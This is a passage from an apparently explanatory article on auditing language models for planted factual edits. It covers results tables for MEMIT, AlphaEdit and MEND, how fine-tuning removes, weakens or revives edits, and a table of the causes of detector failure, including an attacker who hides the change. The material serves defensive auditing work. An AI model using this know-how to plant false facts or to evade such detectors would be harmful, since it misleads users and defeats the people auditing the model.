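| MEMIT | GPT-J | 99.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 77.9% | 43.5% | 45.2% | 81.2% |
| MEMIT | Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 10.2% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 93.1% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-2-7B | 93.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% |
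| MEND | GPT-J | 68.3% | – | 49.8% | – |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 66.6% | – | 48.9% | – |
| MEND | Llama-2-7B | 71.2% | – | 53.0% | – |

How well edits survive fine-tuning depends heavily on the model. Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but left few in Llama-2. AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's, especially in Llama-2. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the rarely used directions that hold AlphaEdit's edits have little effect on the fine-tuning loss, so training can overwrite the edits freely. After fine-tuning with DoRA, MEND's edits kept 73% to 75% of their original success rate in these three models.

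Some of the study's numbers should be treated with caution because they may be inconsistent. The abstract reports that 25.3% of successful AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J failed after fine-tuning, in a test with 10,000 edits. But the overall success rate in that test fell from 89.8% to 50.0%. If both measures used the same criterion, at least 44% of the successful edits must have failed.

The claim that training only some layers removes more edits is also doubtful. For Llama-2 with AlphaEdit and CounterFact, the paper reports success rates for 100 and 1,000 edits of 66.0% and 57.8% after training only the edited layers, and 98.0% and 90.6% after training all layers. But the all-layer figures match the main results for GPT-2 XL after DoRA. The main results for Llama-2 after DoRA are 61.0% and 56.9%, which would reverse the conclusion.

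Fine-tuning also changed hidden states more than editing did, and in a direction nearly perpendicular to editing's. This could move both edited and unedited answers away from a detector's boundary. But in a comparison on GPT-J, fine-tuned and other models separated clearly on prompts from the fine-tuning tasks but were mixed together on prompts about edited facts. The shift may therefore be smaller on the prompts an auditor would use.

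### What a detector can find after fine-tuning

The edits most likely to last may also be the easiest to detect. Cheng and colleagues found that surviving edits had changed the hidden states more than erased ones had, but they compared only 20 prompts of each kind and did not test a detector.

Fine-tuning an edited model can remove the planted answer without restoring the correct one. In one example, an edit changed a person's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". A detector that looks for confident planted answers would probably miss this error, and it could reasonably label the answer "unedited", since nobody planted it. Checking the answer against an encyclopedia would still reveal the error.

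Edits that fine-tuning weakens but does not remove are the most troublesome case. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a planted answer's probability from 95% to 45%, while the original answer rises to 35%. The planted answer is still the most likely one, and a user who samples at a temperature of 1 will get it almost half the time. But a detector that only flags answers above 50% will miss it. *Has this Fact been Edited?* trained its classifiers only on examples from freshly edited models, so they had no weakened edits to learn from.

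**A failed edit can start to work after fine-tuning.** One edit was meant to make a model name English as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The model answered "United States" after the edit, but "English" after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues think that edits made together can interfere with each other, and that fine-tuning may remove the interference. A model that passes an audit before fine-tuning may therefore still give planted answers afterwards.

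### Checking for each cause

A detector may score lower against an attacker who knows the detector and conceals the change than it did on alterations that nobody tried to hide. The table lists when to expect each cause of failure and how to check for it.

| Cause | When to expect it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted baseline | The new facts are better or less well known than the training facts, the prompts have a different format, or the model is a fine-tuned version | Count the flags on answers known to be genuine, and compare AUROC with F1 |
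| Shortcut | Altered and unaltered training examples differ in topic, wording, source or length | Train and test the classifier on the same prompts in the unaltered model, try a text-only classifier, and hold out a whole dataset |
| Weak trace | The editing method spares other knowledge, or the classifier never trained on that method | Make known edits with the method in a copy of the base model and measure recall |
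| Trace in a different part of the model | The detector reads only one layer, or the change affects only the last layers | Repeat the test at several layers and with output probabilities |
| Later fine-tuning | Someone trained the model further after altering it, or its history is unknown | Edit a copy, fine-tune it on similar data and then test the detector; repeat the audit after each round of training |
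| Deliberate concealment | Whoever altered the model had a reason to hide it and could learn how the detector works | Ordinary detection scores cannot reveal this; compare the file with a clean reference if there is one |
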